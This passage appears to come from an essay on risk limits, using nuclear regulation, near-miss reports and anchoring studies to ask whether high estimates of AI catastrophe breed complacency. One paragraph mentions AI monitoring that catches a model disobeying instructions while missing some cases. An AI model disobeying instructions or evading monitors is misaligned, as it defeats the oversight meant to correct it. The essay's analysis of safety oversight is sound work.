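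Safety measures don't always reassure the public either. In 2005 the psychologists Wiedemann and Schütz reported experiments in which some people read about extra precautions that authorities were taking against mobile-phone radiation. These readers tended to become more worried, apparently because they took the precautions as a sign of danger. A company that keeps improving a system after meeting its limit may therefore alarm people, which is one reason Japanese companies might have preferred to do nothing.

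### How to keep people alert

Regulators can legally require companies to keep reducing risk even after it falls below the limit, as Britain does with ALARP. According to Zheng and colleagues, a British nuclear company must justify rejecting an improvement even if its plant already meets the target, but in practice the duty probably has little effect on risks below one in a million per year.

In the United States the burden of proof is on the regulator. The NRC can demand whatever is necessary for "adequate protection" regardless of cost, but to demand more, it must show a substantial gain in safety that is worth the expense. It also uses its numerical goals to screen out proposals that would reduce the risk too little. There is a case for limiting the regulator's demands in this way. In the early 1980s, NRC staff made so many informal demands that some plants wore out their emergency diesel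 generators by testing them too often. Stopping once the risk is below a limit is complacent only if a worthwhile improvement is still available or the estimate of the risk is wrong.

Another option is to tighten the limit over time. French reactors have a safety review every ten years, in which the regulator compares them with the newest designs rather than the standards of the year they were built. Zheng and colleagues want each Japanese company to set its own target at every such review, always below its latest estimate. A company that put its risk at five in 100,000 might have to aim for one in 100,000. Reviews of AI would have to be much more frequent, because a new model may replace the old one within months.

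A target based on a company's own estimate can also give the company a reason to delay safety improvements. Suppose two companies each discover a cheap change that would halve their risk. The company that makes the change immediately gets a stricter target at the next review, while the one that waits has an easy way to meet its next target. A company that exaggerates its risk at the start can also appear to improve merely by correcting the figure. Zheng and colleagues would therefore require companies to commit to physical improvements as well as lower numbers, but a regulator would still have to notice the improvements that a company was holding back.

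The NRC's own remedy in 1979 was to publish the uncertainty with the number. It told staff not to compare the study's overall results with other risks unless they also showed how uncertain the results were, and to mention how hard it is to trust estimates far below anything experience can confirm. It also decided that anyone who received the study from then on would also get Lewis's critique.

Experiments published by van der Bles and colleagues in 2020 suggest that giving a numerical range reduces people's trust in a figure only slightly, and less than saying vaguely that the figure is uncertain. However, the experiments used fairly narrow ranges for statistics such as unemployment. Readers may react very differently to a risk of catastrophe that could be anywhere between one in 100 and one in a million.

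Reports of near misses can show that a system is less safe than its estimate implies. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a similar failure. At both plants, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

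A report helps only if people interpret it correctly, and they often don't. Dillon and Tinsley found in 2008 that people who had learned of a harmless near miss then made riskier choices than people who had not, apparently because they counted the near miss as a success. An AI company might similarly record that its monitoring caught a model disobeying instructions and conclude that the monitoring works. Its staff should also ask what would have happened if the monitoring had failed, and how often it does fail. If it misses one case in five, for every 20 cases it catches, about five others have probably gone unnoticed.

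### Do double-digit estimates make extinction seem normal?

Several leaders of AI companies have put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity at 10% or more. These figures are forecasts, often meant as warnings, not limits on acceptable risk. But someone who hears a chief executive say 25% and sees the company keep building may conclude that reasonable people take a 25% risk.

A stated number could plausibly make people complacent by anchoring their judgment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If an obviously random number can shift guesses that far, a serious estimate from an expert could well shift people's idea of an acceptable risk. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% per company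 per month may be an example, since it looks strict only when compared with the group's figure for full-speed development.

Opinion outside the industry mostly points the other way. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, when high estimates of extinction risk first reached a wide audience. It was still 50% in 2025. ChatGPT became popular in the same period, so the estimates may not have caused the rise, but there is little sign in these figures that the public has grown used to the danger. Better evidence of complacency comes from the poll in which far more American voters thought extinction from AI likely than ranked AI among their top issues. But the pollsters asked only once, so their results can't show whether hearing the estimates made anyone care less.

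Inside AI companies, a run of good luck may cause more complacency than a stated number. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept damaged seals because shuttles kept returning safely despite them. Researchers who release one model after another without a disaster could get used to the risk in the same way, whether or not anyone has put a number on it.

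An experiment could separate these effects. A pollster could randomly divide people into three groups, telling the first nothing, the second that some experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 25%, and the third both that and Russell's limit of at most one in 100 million per year. Each person would then state the highest risk they would accept. If the second group accepted more risk than the first, high estimates would make large risks seem more normal, at least during the survey. If the second group accepted more than the first but the third did not, publishing a strict limit alongside the estimates would be a remedy.
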